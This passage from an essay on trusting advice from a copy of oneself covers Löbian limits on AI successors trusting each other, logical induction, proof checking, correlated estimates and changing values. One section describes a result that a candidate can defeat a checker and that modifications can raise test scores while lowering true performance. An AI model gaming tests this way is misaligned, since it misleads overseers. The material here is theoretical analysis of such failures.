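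The quantity that decreases can be a simple count. Nik Weaver suggested letting an AI act if it has proved that the action is safe, or proved that this is provable, or proved that it is provable that this is provable, and so on. Righty could then act on Lefty's theorem without proving it herself, but only if Lefty's report had a number. If Lefty had relied on another copy's report, Lefty would have to add one to its number, so 1,584 would become 1,585. Someone who followed the numbers back would eventually reach the copy who proved the theorem.

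James Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, uses a related idea to let a program accept itself as its successor. The program must always accept chocolate and must never hand over to a line of successors that would refuse it. It can't accept itself if it has to prove that every later successor will take the chocolate. Payor instead counts a program as good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only successors for which there is a proof that they are good in the same sense. The program looks for such a proof before accepting a successor, so it can easily show that it meets this standard. Payor calls the method brittle. The program still rejects a successor that looks only for a proof that a proof exists, and the method doesn't let one copy conclude A from another copy's statement that it has proved A.

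### Trusting a copy with a weaker system

The simplest way round the obstacle is to give the receiver a stronger system than the adviser's. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus every statement of the form "if T₀ proves A, then A", let T₂ add the same statements about T₁, and so on. If Righty uses T₁ and Lefty uses T₀, Righty can accept any theorem Lefty reports, but Lefty can't accept every theorem Righty reports. If the machine copies Righty's system exactly into Lefty, so that both use T₁, neither can accept every theorem the other reports.

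Suppose Pre uses T₃ and wants a line of copies in which each can prove that the next reasons soundly. The first copy must use T₂, the second T₁ and the third T₀. The third copy can prove soundness only for a system weaker than Peano arithmetic. Starting with T₁₀₀ would allow more copies, but each would still have to use a weaker system than the one before it.

Pre can't solve this problem by adding an axiom that her own enlarged system is sound. If the enlarged system contains "if this system proves A, then A" for every A, then by Löb's theorem it proves every A, including 0 = 1.

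The loss may be small for a single copy. A Lefty with T₀ can still do nearly all ordinary arithmetic, though she cannot prove some statements that Pre could, such as that T₀ is consistent. The loss matters more for a mind that expects to make copies of copies indefinitely.

### When Löb's theorem helps copies

Copies can sometimes use Löb's theorem to prove things about each other. *Math for AI safety* describes FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if and only if it finds a proof, in the formal theory T, that the other will cooperate with it. Two copies of FairBot cooperate, even though each copy's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. To see why, let A be the statement "both copies cooperate", and let □A mean "T proves A". If T proves A, each copy will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate, so A is true. This follows from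 the programs' code, so T proves □A → A. By Löb's theorem, T proves A, so both copies cooperate.

That version allows an unlimited search. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), each copy searches only for proofs up to a certain length, and the two still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

A proof that the copies will cooperate causes them to cooperate. Righty can't use this trick to establish that Lefty's theorems are true, because a proof about prime numbers, for example, has no effect on prime numbers.

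### Trusting a later self to be probably right

Righty might settle for being nearly sure that Lefty's conclusions are true. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities, but that alone doesn't show that such reasoning supports trust.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proved a positive result about an algorithm called a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day as a slow theorem prover produces more theorems. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Roughly, the prices must not let any trader with an efficient strategy and a limited amount to lose make unlimited profits.

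From this requirement they derive a self-trust theorem. In simplified form, it is

P_now(A | P_later(A) > p) ≳ p

The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from a shortfall that shrinks to zero as the days pass". Suppose Righty is a logical inductor and is 30% sure of A. If she learned that she would later be more than 95% sure of A, she should immediately become at least about 95% sure of it.

This resembles Reflection, the rule that a person should defer to her later opinions, but it accounts for paradoxes. One example is the sentence "On day 2,000, Righty will be less than 50% sure of this sentence." If she will be exactly 50% sure on that day, the sentence is false, so she would be wrong to defer to her later self. The theorem avoids this problem by slightly blurring the threshold p, which *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes as giving the earlier self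 only limited-precision access to the later self's beliefs. If Righty learns only that her later confidence will be extremely close to 50%, she can be about 50% sure herself.

The theorem is about one mind at two times, but it also applies to a copy that runs faster. Suppose Lefty runs the same algorithm as Righty on a faster computer, with the same theorems arriving in the same order. Lefty's opinions today are the ones Righty will hold later, so if Righty knows this, she can defer to Lefty. Under Hedden's rule, an exact copy had no authority over the mind she came from, but here Lefty has some simply because she has run more steps of the algorithm. The theorem would not cover a Lefty who had also seen different evidence in an archive.

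According to Garrabrant and colleagues, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, a logical inductor that uses it as its axioms also becomes almost certain over time that no proof of a contradiction exists up to a given length. Any computable formula can set that length for each day, however fast the formula grows. But the inductor's probability that no such proof exists at any length never reaches 1, even after infinite time. Righty could thus become very confident about any proof Lefty could write down without ever being certain about all possible proofs.

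Righty still can't work out from these results how far to trust Lefty on a particular day. Some of the guarantees hold only in the limit, and others hold as the days go by, but with poor bounds on how fast the errors shrink. Early opinions can be almost anything. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves call the algorithm impractical.

Later work hasn't closed the gap. Demski and colleagues ask when a mind that maximises expected value would leave a later self's decisions alone, given the chance to change them. In their best result, the mind can do so without knowing what those decisions will be, provided it already values its later choice at least as highly as it would if it knew what that choice was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They add that logical induction doesn't yet provide everything a realistic version would need. *Self-Reference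 in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the goal of exact certification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

### What Righty can do without a general proof

Even if Righty found a proof in T that T is sound, it wouldn't be good evidence of T's soundness, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that it is sound. Relying on the proof would be circular, like Righty's attempt to check her memory with her eyesight.

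*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the theorem rules out only claiming in advance that one's own reasoning is sound, and that people use formal reasoning every day without making such claims. This seems right for a mind that can rely on something it hasn't proved. Pre could have built a copy that accepts whatever other copies report. If T is sound and the reports are honest, that copy would never go wrong. The obstacle returns only if the copy must prove that this policy is safe before following it.

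Righty can also ask Lefty to send the proof. She can check each line by the rules of T, and when she reaches the end she has proved A herself, without assuming anything about Lefty. Checking a proof is usually much quicker than finding one, and a computer can do it. For example, *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) provides its three main theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

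If the proof is too long to send, Lefty could report its length. For any fixed length, T can prove that if A has a proof that short, then A is true. Either such a proof exists and T proves A, or T can prove that none exists by checking every proof up to that length. This search would take far longer than reading Lefty's proof, so the result is more useful for showing the limits of what Löb's theorem rules out than as a practical method, and Righty would do better to repeat the work herself.

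Righty can also rely on Lefty's record. Suppose she picks 300 of Lefty's reported theorems at random, asks for the proofs and finds no mistakes. If 1% of the reports were wrong, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. She would have good reason to accept the next report of the same kind unchecked. But if T has a false axiom, she will approve every proof that uses it, so she should also test some of the results by calculation or show them to someone who doesn't accept all of T's axioms.

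Checking is harder if Righty wants to know whether somebody's changes to Lefty are improvements. Moser and colleagues prove that no program can always answer that question correctly about other programs. Their proof uses a candidate that runs the checker on its own code, then performs badly if the checker approves it and well if the checker rejects it. Even a checker that makes random choices has more than a one-in-three chance of error on some candidate.

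A checker that runs a limited number of candidates for a limited time can find any that score better on its tests. But Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes that each raise the test score while lowering true performance. Lefty probably isn't trying to outwit a checker, so the first result need not worry Righty much. Moser and colleagues' result is a better reason for caution, because it requires only that the tests leave something out.

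Most of Lefty's advice depends on more than logic. Her case against the late letters rests partly on a laboratory report about a pigment, and a proof that she reasons soundly wouldn't show that she had read the report correctly.

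## How separate experience changes the worth of a copy's factual advice

Lefty has been away for only a week, but Hanson has asked his readers about copies who have lived apart for decades. In his story, somebody copied you a century ago, when you were ten, and many thousands of exact copies have since come from that first one. Most grew up to do one of the few jobs in which copies of you can compete. A few dozen more start every year, often trained in part by older copies. Their training is slightly newer because customers and technology change. Hanson asks how far a younger copy would trust an older one's advice about work, friends or love, even if she didn't understand it.

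Young people today can reasonably be wary of their elders' advice because the elders are different from them and because times change. Copying weakens only the first reason. Hanson thinks copies would also look for excuses to ignore advice when they dislike it or see the adviser as a rival. People already do this, though they say in the abstract that they want advice from those with more experience.

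One reader replied that rivalry would matter more than being a copy. He gives advice freely when he teaches chess but not when he plays in a tournament, and two colleagues who want the same job may disagree about whether they are rivals. Another reader said older copies should describe their experience instead of giving advice, because no two situations are the same. Neither reply settles how much a younger copy should believe an older one who is honest and wants to help.

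### Whether trust should fade with connectedness

One answer is that a copy deserves less trust as she becomes less psychologically connected to the receiver. Parfit made a similar argument about concern. He held that a person can rationally care less about her distant future because fewer and weaker psychological links connect her to it, not because it is distant. Similarly, a man can reasonably leave more money to his children than to his cousins, even though in one sense they are all equally his relatives.

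Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, extends this idea from a person's own future to other minds, including copies of an AI system. An agent should judge an outcome by adding up

c × w

for everyone affected, where w is an individual's wellbeing and c, between 0 and 1, is how much of the agent's identity that individual carries. Two copies are highly connected at first and become less so as they gain different memories and skills.

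Hendrycks suggests measuring c by treating an identity as a collection of separate pieces of information and dividing the credit for each piece equally among everyone who has it. Suppose Righty's identity consists of 100 equally large pieces. Lefty shares 98 of them, and nobody else has any. Lefty gets half the credit for each shared piece, so Lefty's connectedness to Righty is 0.49, and Righty's connectedness to herself is 0.51.

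Hendrycks uses connectedness to weight wellbeing, not belief, and it works badly for belief. Suppose Righty is 50% sure that the late letters are forgeries and Lefty is 90% sure. If Righty weighted their opinions by connectedness, she would end up about 70% sure. But if she has learned nothing new about the letters herself, she should move all the way to 90%, as Hedden's rule for better-informed advisers recommends. The main reason to ask Lefty is what she learned in the archive. That knowledge isn't part of Righty's identity, so it adds nothing to Lefty's connectedness, and her opinion would get the same weight if she had learned nothing there.

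A copy's share of the shared identity also depends on how many copies exist, which doesn't affect how well it judges letters. If the machine had made a thousand duplicates, each would carry about a thousandth of that identity. That may be a sensible way to divide concern, since losing one of a thousand identical copies loses little that is unique.

Hedden doubts that anyone could turn degrees of connectedness into a precise rule for belief. He thinks it would be arbitrary to set a cut-off, with full authority above some level of connectedness and none below it. Righty's weighted average is precise, but Hedden's main objection still applies, because connectedness is not evidence about the letters.

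Connectedness can still be evidence about how reliable someone is. Righty knows Lefty's abilities mainly from Pre's career, and that record becomes a poorer guide the longer Lefty lives apart from Righty. So low connectedness should make Righty less certain of Lefty's ability, but it doesn't show that Lefty has got worse. After fifty years without news, Righty should probably treat Lefty much like any other manuscript scholar with similar training. If Righty then saw Lefty's results on a hundred recent letters, the number of childhood memories they shared would hardly matter, except as a clue to whether they still made the same mistakes.

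### How a less accurate copy can help more

Separate experience can make Lefty a worse judge and still make her more useful to Righty. Suppose Righty wants to combine her estimate of the year someone wrote a letter with Lefty's. Righty's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 10 years, and neither woman tends to guess too early or too late.

The best weights depend on both women's typical errors and on how correlated their errors are. *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces the method for pairs of forecasts to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, and Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, sets out the same calculation for measurements in physics. If R is Righty's typical error, L is Lefty's and r is the correlation, the weight on Lefty's estimate should be

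(R² − rRL) / (R² + L² − 2rRL)

Righty's own estimate gets the rest. The squared error of the combined estimate is then, on average,

R²L²(1 − r²) / (R² + L² − 2rRL)

The table applies these formulas to four versions of Lefty, with invented errors and correlations.

| Lefty | Typical error (years) | Correlation with Righty's errors | Weight on Lefty | Combined error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
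| Fresh copy | 10 | 0.9 | 50% | 9.75 |
| Long apart | 12 | 0.4 | 35% | 9.0 |
| Fresh but careless | 15 | 0.6 | 7% | 9.97 |
| Long apart, same mistakes | 12 | 0.83 | 0% | 10 |

The fresh copy is more accurate than Lefty, who has been apart from Righty for a long time, but she improves Righty's estimate by only 2.5%, while Lefty improves it by nearly 10%. At a correlation of 0.4, Lefty's typical error could rise to about 16 years before she helped no more than the fresh copy.

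Lista explains the weights by splitting each error into a part that both estimates share and a part that belongs to only one of them. With the fresh copy, the shared part is typically 9.5 years and each woman's separate part is only 3.2. After the long separation, the shared part is 6.9 years, Righty's separate part is 7.2 and Lefty's is 9.8, which lets much more of the error cancel.

This also explains why the careless copy is nearly useless even though the correlation has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6. She still makes all the mistakes that the fresh copy shared with Righty, and she adds random ones of her own. A lower correlation therefore makes a copy's advice more useful only if the shared part of the error has shrunk. That part may shrink without any new learning, since the casino players' errors were less correlated when they waited several weeks between guesses.

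Lefty's estimate gets no weight when the correlation equals Righty's typical error divided by Lefty's, which here is 10/12, or 0.83. This happens if Lefty has only part of Righty's evidence, a case that *Combining parameter values or p-values* (2017) describes for two analyses of the same data. Suppose Righty dates the letter from 36 equally informative clues and Lefty from 25 of the same 36. If their errors come only from chance variation in the clues, typical errors of 10 and 12 years mean a correlation of exactly 10/12, so Lefty has nothing to add. If Righty treated the two estimates as independent, she would think combining them had cut her typical error to 7.7 years, when it had risen from 10 to 10.4.

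Above that point, the best weight on Lefty's answer is negative. Suppose Lefty's typical error is 12 years and the correlation is 0.9. If Righty says 1890 and Lefty says 1900, the best estimate is about 1887. Lefty tends to make the same mistakes as Righty, but slightly larger, so her later date suggests that Righty's is already too late. Nisius (2014), in *On the combination of correlated estimates of a physics observable*, simulated five million pairs of estimates and found that the true value lay between the two in only about 14% of cases at a correlation of 0.9, and in only half even when the errors were independent.

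Righty should be slow to act on a negative weight, because she would need to know the correlation well. If she moved her estimate to 1887 because she believed the correlation was 0.9, and it was really 0.4, her typical error with that weighting would be 11.9 years, which is worse than if she ignored Lefty. She could measure the correlation by having both of them date letters whose true dates are known, but with only twenty letters, a true correlation of 0.4 could easily be measured as anything from 0 to 0.7.

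A plain average is often a good compromise. *High-dimensional point forecast combinations for emergency department demand* (2025), which combines sixteen forecasting models, describes equal weights as often very hard to beat. With the Lefty who has long been apart, a plain average would give a typical error of 9.2 years, only slightly worse than the best weights. With the careless Lefty, the error would be 11.2 years, so Righty still needs to find out roughly how accurate Lefty is.

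### What has changed, and how to tell

Elga distinguishes deferring to an adviser's information from deferring to her judgement in using it. Experience can change either. Lefty may have seen new evidence, learned a new skill, fallen behind, suffered some damage or started listening to different people.

New evidence is the easiest change to detect, because Lefty can list what she has seen since the copying, and Righty already knows what they had in common before that. A stranger would have to go through his whole career to work out which sources he and Righty shared. Lefty's list would be short after a week but very long after thirty years, and by then she would have forgotten where she learned many things. Righty could still ask for the sources behind this particular claim and read the ones she doesn't know.

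A new skill is harder to recognise, since someone without it may not be able to follow the reasoning behind it. Suppose Lefty has learned to date paper by touch. Righty can't check this by judging Lefty's explanations, so she has to look at results. Twenty letters may be too few. If Lefty still judged 80% correctly, as Pre did, she would get at least 18 out of 20 about one time in five, and Righty might mistake this luck for improvement. With a hundred letters, an unchanged Lefty would have less than a 1% chance of getting at least 90 right.

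The age of the results matters too. In the study of emergency departments, one way of weighting the forecasts uses only each model's latest error, and another uses its whole record. A single result is mostly noise, but a long record may be out of date if the forecaster has changed. Righty should give more weight to Lefty's recent work if she has reason to think Lefty has changed, and more to the whole record, including Pre's, if she doesn't.

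Outdated knowledge makes Lefty wrong about things she once had right. Suppose she is 90% sure of forgery partly because of a watermark, which she dated from a standard catalogue. Righty knows that the publisher has since corrected the catalogue, and that the watermark is no evidence either way. Elga's advice for such cases is to treat the adviser as a "guru", which means believing what she would believe if she had your extra information:

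P(H | the adviser's opinions are P′) = P′(H | X)

Here P is your degree of belief, P′ is the adviser's, and X is what you know and she doesn't. In his example, a weather forecaster doesn't know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds, so you should ask how likely she would think rain is if she knew about the seeding.

If Lefty says that the watermark tripled her odds of forgery, Righty can reverse that step. The odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so Righty should be 75% sure. She couldn't do this if Lefty had sent only her final 90%. To find out whether Lefty is generally out of date, Righty can ask her a few questions whose accepted answers have recently changed. Lefty can test Righty the same way, since Righty may be the one with the old catalogue.

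A copy may not know how out of date her information is. Elga describes someone without a watch waiting for a train that will arrive in exactly an hour, if it arrives at all. After 55 minutes she has begun to doubt that it will come, because for all she knows the hour is already over. She doubts it only because she has lost track of time, so anyone who knows the time should ask what she would think if she knew it too. Similarly, if somebody restarted a saved copy of Pre after ten years, Righty should tell her the date before asking whether their subject's daughter was still alive.

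A person whose judgement is damaged may still feel entirely sure of herself, like a drunk person who believes he can drive home safely. Sometimes an adviser's opinion is so strange that it is a reason to doubt her. Elga would believe his forecaster if she predicted snow, but if she predicted a rain of eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy.

To detect subtler damage, Righty has to compare Lefty's judgments with Pre's. Righty could give Lefty letters that Pre judged before the copying and whose authorship has since become certain. Lower accuracy than Pre's on those letters would suggest damage, whereas lower accuracy on new letters might only mean that the new ones are harder. Righty should take the same test, since the machine could have damaged them both. If Lefty has only forgotten something, Pre's notebooks may be a better guide than Lefty is now. Spohn (2023) proposes a separate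 backward-looking principle for forgetting and other unfavourable changes, alongside the forward-looking principle of Reflection.

Finally, Lefty may have new informants. Suppose she has lunch with the archivist every day and has come to share his views about ink. That may help Righty at first, because the archivist's mistakes probably differ from Pre's. But if Righty also asks the archivist, she may count his opinion twice. Righty should ask Lefty who told her what, and check whether Lefty now makes mistakes that are typical of the archivist and that Pre never made.

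### Following advice without understanding it

Unlike ordinary advisers, Hanson's older copies have experience of thousands of lives that began with the same mind. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* describes a similar advantage in an imagined world of clones, who share genes but not memories. Senior members of a clan know tricks for coping with their shared quirks, and its teachers can predict what their pupils will misunderstand. Hanson's copies also share their first ten years. If most of the older copies found that they made careless mistakes after working through the night, a younger copy has good reason to expect the same, even if nobody can explain why.

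Such knowledge can depend on conditions that nobody has noticed. In the clone world, a clan prone to coeliac disease might always cook without gluten, and a member who left might learn why only when she fell ill years later. Some of the clan's discoveries might not work for anyone else, and the clan might not know which. The younger copies in Hanson's story share the older ones' quirks but will work with different customers and technology, so they should trust unexplained advice more when it is about how their kind of mind works than when it is about the job.

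A younger copy who doesn't know the reason for a piece of advice can't work out what the adviser would think if she knew what had changed. Suppose an older copy tells her never to take work from small firms. If the reason is that such work bores people like them, the advice is probably still good. If the reason is that small firms used to pay late, new payment systems may have made the advice obsolete. One of Hanson's readers suggested that older copies describe the experience behind their advice, which would help, but some will have forgotten it.

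The copies could also test the advice. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* estimates that experiments on clones could need a tenth as many people or fewer, for traits that depend heavily on genes, because clones differ so little to begin with. Each year, half of the new copies, chosen by lot, could follow the rule about small firms while the other half ignored it. After a few years they would know whether the rule still worked, even if nobody remembered the reason for it.

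## Advice from a copy whose values have changed

Two copies who agree on every fact can still recommend opposite things if their values differ. When a younger copy asks an older one whether small firms pay late, the older copy can be right or wrong about the answer. When she asks whether to work for a small firm, the answer also depends on what the older copy cares about.

### The same facts and opposite advice

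Suppose ten years after the machine, Righty has two job offers. Job A is at a small museum, where she could choose her own subjects but would earn little. Job B is at an auction house, which pays well but tells its experts what to work on. Lefty has done both kinds of work, and Righty accepts her scores out of ten for the freedom and income each job offers. Righty gives freedom a weight of 0.7 and income a weight of 0.3. Lefty once had the same weights but has since reversed them.

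| Job | Freedom | Income | Total with Righty's weights | Total with Lefty's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 5.2 | 6.8 |

Lefty will recommend job B without having made a mistake. But if Righty takes that advice, she ends up with a job worth 1.6 points less by her own weights. She should accept Lefty's scores but redo the sum using those weights.

Changed values don't always spoil a recommendation. If job A scored 7 for income, Lefty would prefer it too, by 7.3 to 6.8. Righty can also learn from a recommendation that goes against Lefty's known leanings. If Lefty, who now cares more about money, recommends the freer and worse-paid job, Righty can follow that advice without knowing the scores. The extra freedom must make up for the lost income even by Lefty's values, so it more than makes up for it by Righty's.

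The scores can themselves depend on values. Lefty might call a job free because she can leave at five, while to Righty a free job is one where she chooses her own subjects. Righty would do better to ask what Lefty did on an ordinary workday. Even then, if Lefty says she was bored, Righty can expect to be bored too only if the same things still bore them both.

It also matters why Lefty's weights changed. Perhaps she spent a year unable to afford medical treatment, and Pre had cared little about income only because she assumed a scholar's salary would cover it. Lefty then has information that may lead Righty to change her own weights when she hears it. If ten years among rich collectors simply gave Lefty a taste for expensive furniture, Righty has no such reason to follow her.

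The two kinds of change can be hard to separate. Patheos' *Epistemology for Time-Travelers* (2012) imagines a visit from your future self, who has converted to a religion you reject. She can't tell you why, but she will discuss what counts as good evidence until you agree that you share the same standards. This would give you some reason to think she had found good evidence. But people also join religions for company or comfort, and sharing her standards wouldn't show you whether she had converted for those reasons.

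### How much people expect to change

Righty might assume that Lefty still wants what Pre wanted, since Righty doesn't feel she has changed much herself. The best-known research on such expectations suggests she should check. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through the website of a French television programme. In the study of values, 2,717 people rated how important ten things, such as success and security, were to them. Some then gave the ratings they would have given ten years earlier, and others the ratings they expected to give ten years later.

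The researchers compared people of each age with people ten years older, so the predictions of 30-year-olds, for example, covered the same decade of life as the memories of 40-year-olds. At every age, people predicted less change than the older group remembered. The same was true of personality and of preferences such as favourite music and best friend. In a smaller study of 170 people, some participants said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while others said only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier.

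An obvious weakness is that people may misremember their past selves. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, wrote that the effect would be easier to believe with data on actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues had such data for personality, measured as a correlation where a higher figure means less change. The correlation was 0.52 in a separate survey that tested the same people about a decade apart, 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change. So people seemed to remember about the right amount of change but predict too little, although the survey used a different questionnaire. The study of values had no such check.

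People might also expect to change but not know how, in which case their current answer could be their best prediction. To test this, the researchers asked another 1,163 people simply how much they had changed as a person and how much they expected to change. Participants again expected less change than older people remembered.

Later researchers followed the same people over time, but they measured life satisfaction, which is not a value. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction*, found that most people in a long-running American survey had either predicted the change in their satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, analysed the same survey and concluded that people had expected too little change.

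The figures in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) show how both could be right. On a scale from 0 to 10, people predicted an average change of 0.82 points, up or down, and their answers changed by an average of 0.97. Of the 2,390 people, 36% had expected too little change, 38% were about right and 26% had expected too much. So more people underestimated change than overestimated it, but most people didn't underestimate it. Part of the gap between predicted and measured change may be noise, because a bad mood on the day of the survey adds to measured change but not to predicted change.

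There is now stronger evidence that people underestimate how much personality changes. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) reports that 887 Americans rated personality traits as changing less over a lifetime than nearly everything else on a list that included income, health and self-esteem. In data on 166,971 people from four countries, average personality changed about as much as those other things, and often more. However, the participants were rating people in general rather than predicting their own future.

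The effect may not be universal. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected less change in their basic values than they remembered, while Chinese participants expected about as much. Some predictions of stability may also be reasonable. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, young adults thought they had become more outgoing but would stay as they were, which is roughly what happens to people their age.

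The evidence that people underestimate how much their values change is suggestive, but it rests on memory. Copying would allow a better test. If someone had kept the original scan, Righty could ask both Lefty and a fresh copy of Pre how much salary they would give up to choose their own subjects. Righty should answer too, since she may be the one who has changed.

### The young Russian and his older self

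If their values do differ, Righty might wonder which of them still speaks for Pre. Parfit raised a similar problem with a story about a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

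The Russian does lose his ideals, and in middle age he asks his wife to revoke the document. Normally the person who received a promise can cancel it. There are exceptions, as when someone makes you promise never to give him cigarettes and later begs for one because craving has clouded his judgement. But the Russian's judgement is clear, and he just wants different things. Parfit thinks the Russian's wife may still feel bound, because she made the promise to a young man who, in a sense, no longer exists. On this view, the middle-aged man is a "later self" who can't release her on the young man's behalf. Parfit doesn't claim that his theory of personal identity proves such a view, only that it makes it more plausible.

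In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) objects that the same reasoning undermines the document. If the older man is so different that he can't release his wife from her promise to the young man, then the young man had no right to give away the older man's land. The wife has grown older too, so her later self may no longer be bound by the promise. The husband has lost his socialism but kept some of his memories and traits, so he may still have some right to release her. Beck adds that the document gives a say only to the young man's wife, and if he has ceased to exist, she is now his widow.

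Suppose a machine had saved a copy of the young man, and the wife could wake him. He could hold her to the promise or release her from it, and his choice would largely settle what she owed him. But he would have no better claim than before to the older man's land, so Beck's first objection would remain.

Righty's case is easier because she and Lefty can each choose their own job, and neither has to give up anything to the other. Righty can act on her own values without proving that she is truer to Pre. Their case would be much closer to the Russian's problem if Pre had left them one shared collection of letters, with instructions to give it to a library, and Lefty now wanted to sell it.

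### When the experience changes the judge

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can change a person. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what something is like and she couldn't have learned this any other way. It is personally transformative if it changes what she cares about. Becoming a parent can change someone in both ways.

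Paul gives the example of an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have already accepted, and they tell you that they love it and that you can't understand it as a human. They know something you don't, but their approval isn't surprising, since they are now vampires themselves.

Suppose Lefty has had a child and urges Righty to do the same. Lefty's report is more useful than a friend's because she started with Righty's temperament and can show how someone like Righty responds to parenthood. Righty still won't know what being a parent is like, but she can better guess how much she would come to enjoy it.

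Lefty's approval is weaker evidence that parenthood would suit Righty's present values. Suppose 90% of new parents would recommend parenthood whether or not it suited the values they had before, because caring for the child would have given them new ones. Lefty's recommendation would then leave Righty's odds unchanged. Righty could still learn from what Lefty says about sleep, money and time with friends, and from the fact that Lefty is happy, if Righty values being happy.

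But even a happy later self may not reassure the earlier one. Parfit quotes a passage from Marcel Proust about the dread of losing the people we love. The narrator finds it even crueller that he will one day stop minding the loss. Telling him that his future self will be perfectly content would only confirm his fear.

Paul suggests that a person can choose a transformative experience to discover what her new life and preferences would be. A copy complicates this because Lefty has already discovered much of what Righty would learn. Righty can see roughly who she would become, so she has to decide whether she wants to become that person.

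### "You'll be glad you did it"

Lefty might say she is glad she had a child and that Righty would be too. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that this is a poor reason even when it is true. In one of his examples, Deborah can try to become pregnant now or wait three months. She has a virus that would make a child conceived now very likely to develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she doesn't wait, she will love that child and be glad she had him rather than another child. But she would love a later child just as much, and she now strongly prefers to wait. Pettigrew thinks being glad afterwards doesn't justify trying to become pregnant now.

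He also argues that being glad involves the wrong comparison. Suppose one pill makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. Another makes you hate both, but hate chocolate slightly less. You can have the first pill with the sorbet or the second with the chocolate. Either way, you will prefer chocolate to sorbet. But you should obviously choose the first pill and the sorbet, because you would love that sorbet and hate that chocolate. The right comparison is between how much you would like the sorbet after the first pill and how much you would like the chocolate after the second.

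Ordinary people can rarely make that comparison, because they live only one of the two lives. Copies could come closer to making it. If one copy had a child and another didn't, Righty could ask each how satisfied she was with her own life and ignore her opinion of the other's life.

Regret can be as misleading as approval. Pettigrew describes a would-be novelist, Cheragh, who knows that writing her book will raise her literary standards so much that she will regret writing it. Suppose Lefty has written such a novel and advises Righty not to write one. If Righty reads it and thinks it is wonderful, she and Lefty may still agree about what is on the page, and Lefty's regret may come from the standards she acquired by writing it. But Lefty may also be the better judge now, and Righty can't learn that just from liking the book.

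### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew's own proposal is that a person should choose as if she were a group of past, present and future selves. She scores each option by how much each self would value the life it leads to, multiplies each score by the weight she gives that self, and adds up the results. His main example is Aneri, who can become a conservation officer or a police officer. Her past and present selves would give the conservation job 6 and the police job 2. If she joins the police, however, the work will change her values and she will come to give it 18. If she becomes a conservation officer, her values will stay the same, so that job scores 6 throughout. With weights that add up to 1 and a weight of *w* on her future police self, the police job scores

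2(1 − *w*) + 18*w*

This is more than 6 only if *w* is greater than a quarter.

If Aneri gave her past, present and future selves a third of the weight each, she would therefore join the police. Pettigrew is uneasy about equal weights because they can favour accepting an oppressive society over improving it, if a person would become contented enough with the oppression. He suggests giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to the person's present values, at least on matters relevant to the decision. This extends Parfit's idea that psychological connectedness affects how much a person should care about her future selves.

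The closeness rule also stops a future self from winning just by wanting something very badly. Fernando, another of Pettigrew's characters, wants to sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that when he retires he will want to leave the money to his children. The more strongly his older self objects, the further that self's values are from Fernando's and the less weight they get.

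Suppose Righty expects the auction house to change her as it changed Lefty. If she ignores her past selves, job A still scores 6.8. Her present self gives job B 5.2 and the self it would produce gives it 6.8, so job B can't beat job A whatever weights she chooses. If job B instead made her care only about income, her future self would give it 8, and it would beat job A only if she gave that self more than 57% of the weight. Under Pettigrew's rule, she should probably give a self with such different values much less weight than that.

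Lefty is evidence of what a future Righty might want, but she is not one of Righty's future selves, so her own preferences have no weight in this sum. If the choice would also affect Lefty's life, Righty should give her the same consideration as anyone else.

The method requires different selves to use the same scale. Aneri's 18 is useful only if a point would mean the same to her as a police officer as it does now. Copies would raise the same problem, since a copy who had become more cheerful might give everything high scores.

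Favouring similar values also protects bad ones. If Pre was a snob and Lefty has grown out of it, then under the rule a snobbish Righty should discount Lefty's advice on exactly the matters where Lefty has improved. Pettigrew considers giving no weight to selves with unacceptable values, but this requires a standard for what is acceptable. Many philosophers have tried to base one on what a person would want if she knew more.

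### The adviser who knows everything

According to ideal adviser theories, what is good for a person depends on what a better-informed version of her would want for her. Peter Railton, who proposed a version in 1986, gives the example of a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and longs for milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed and rational Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead, and Railton thinks this is what makes clear fluids good for him.

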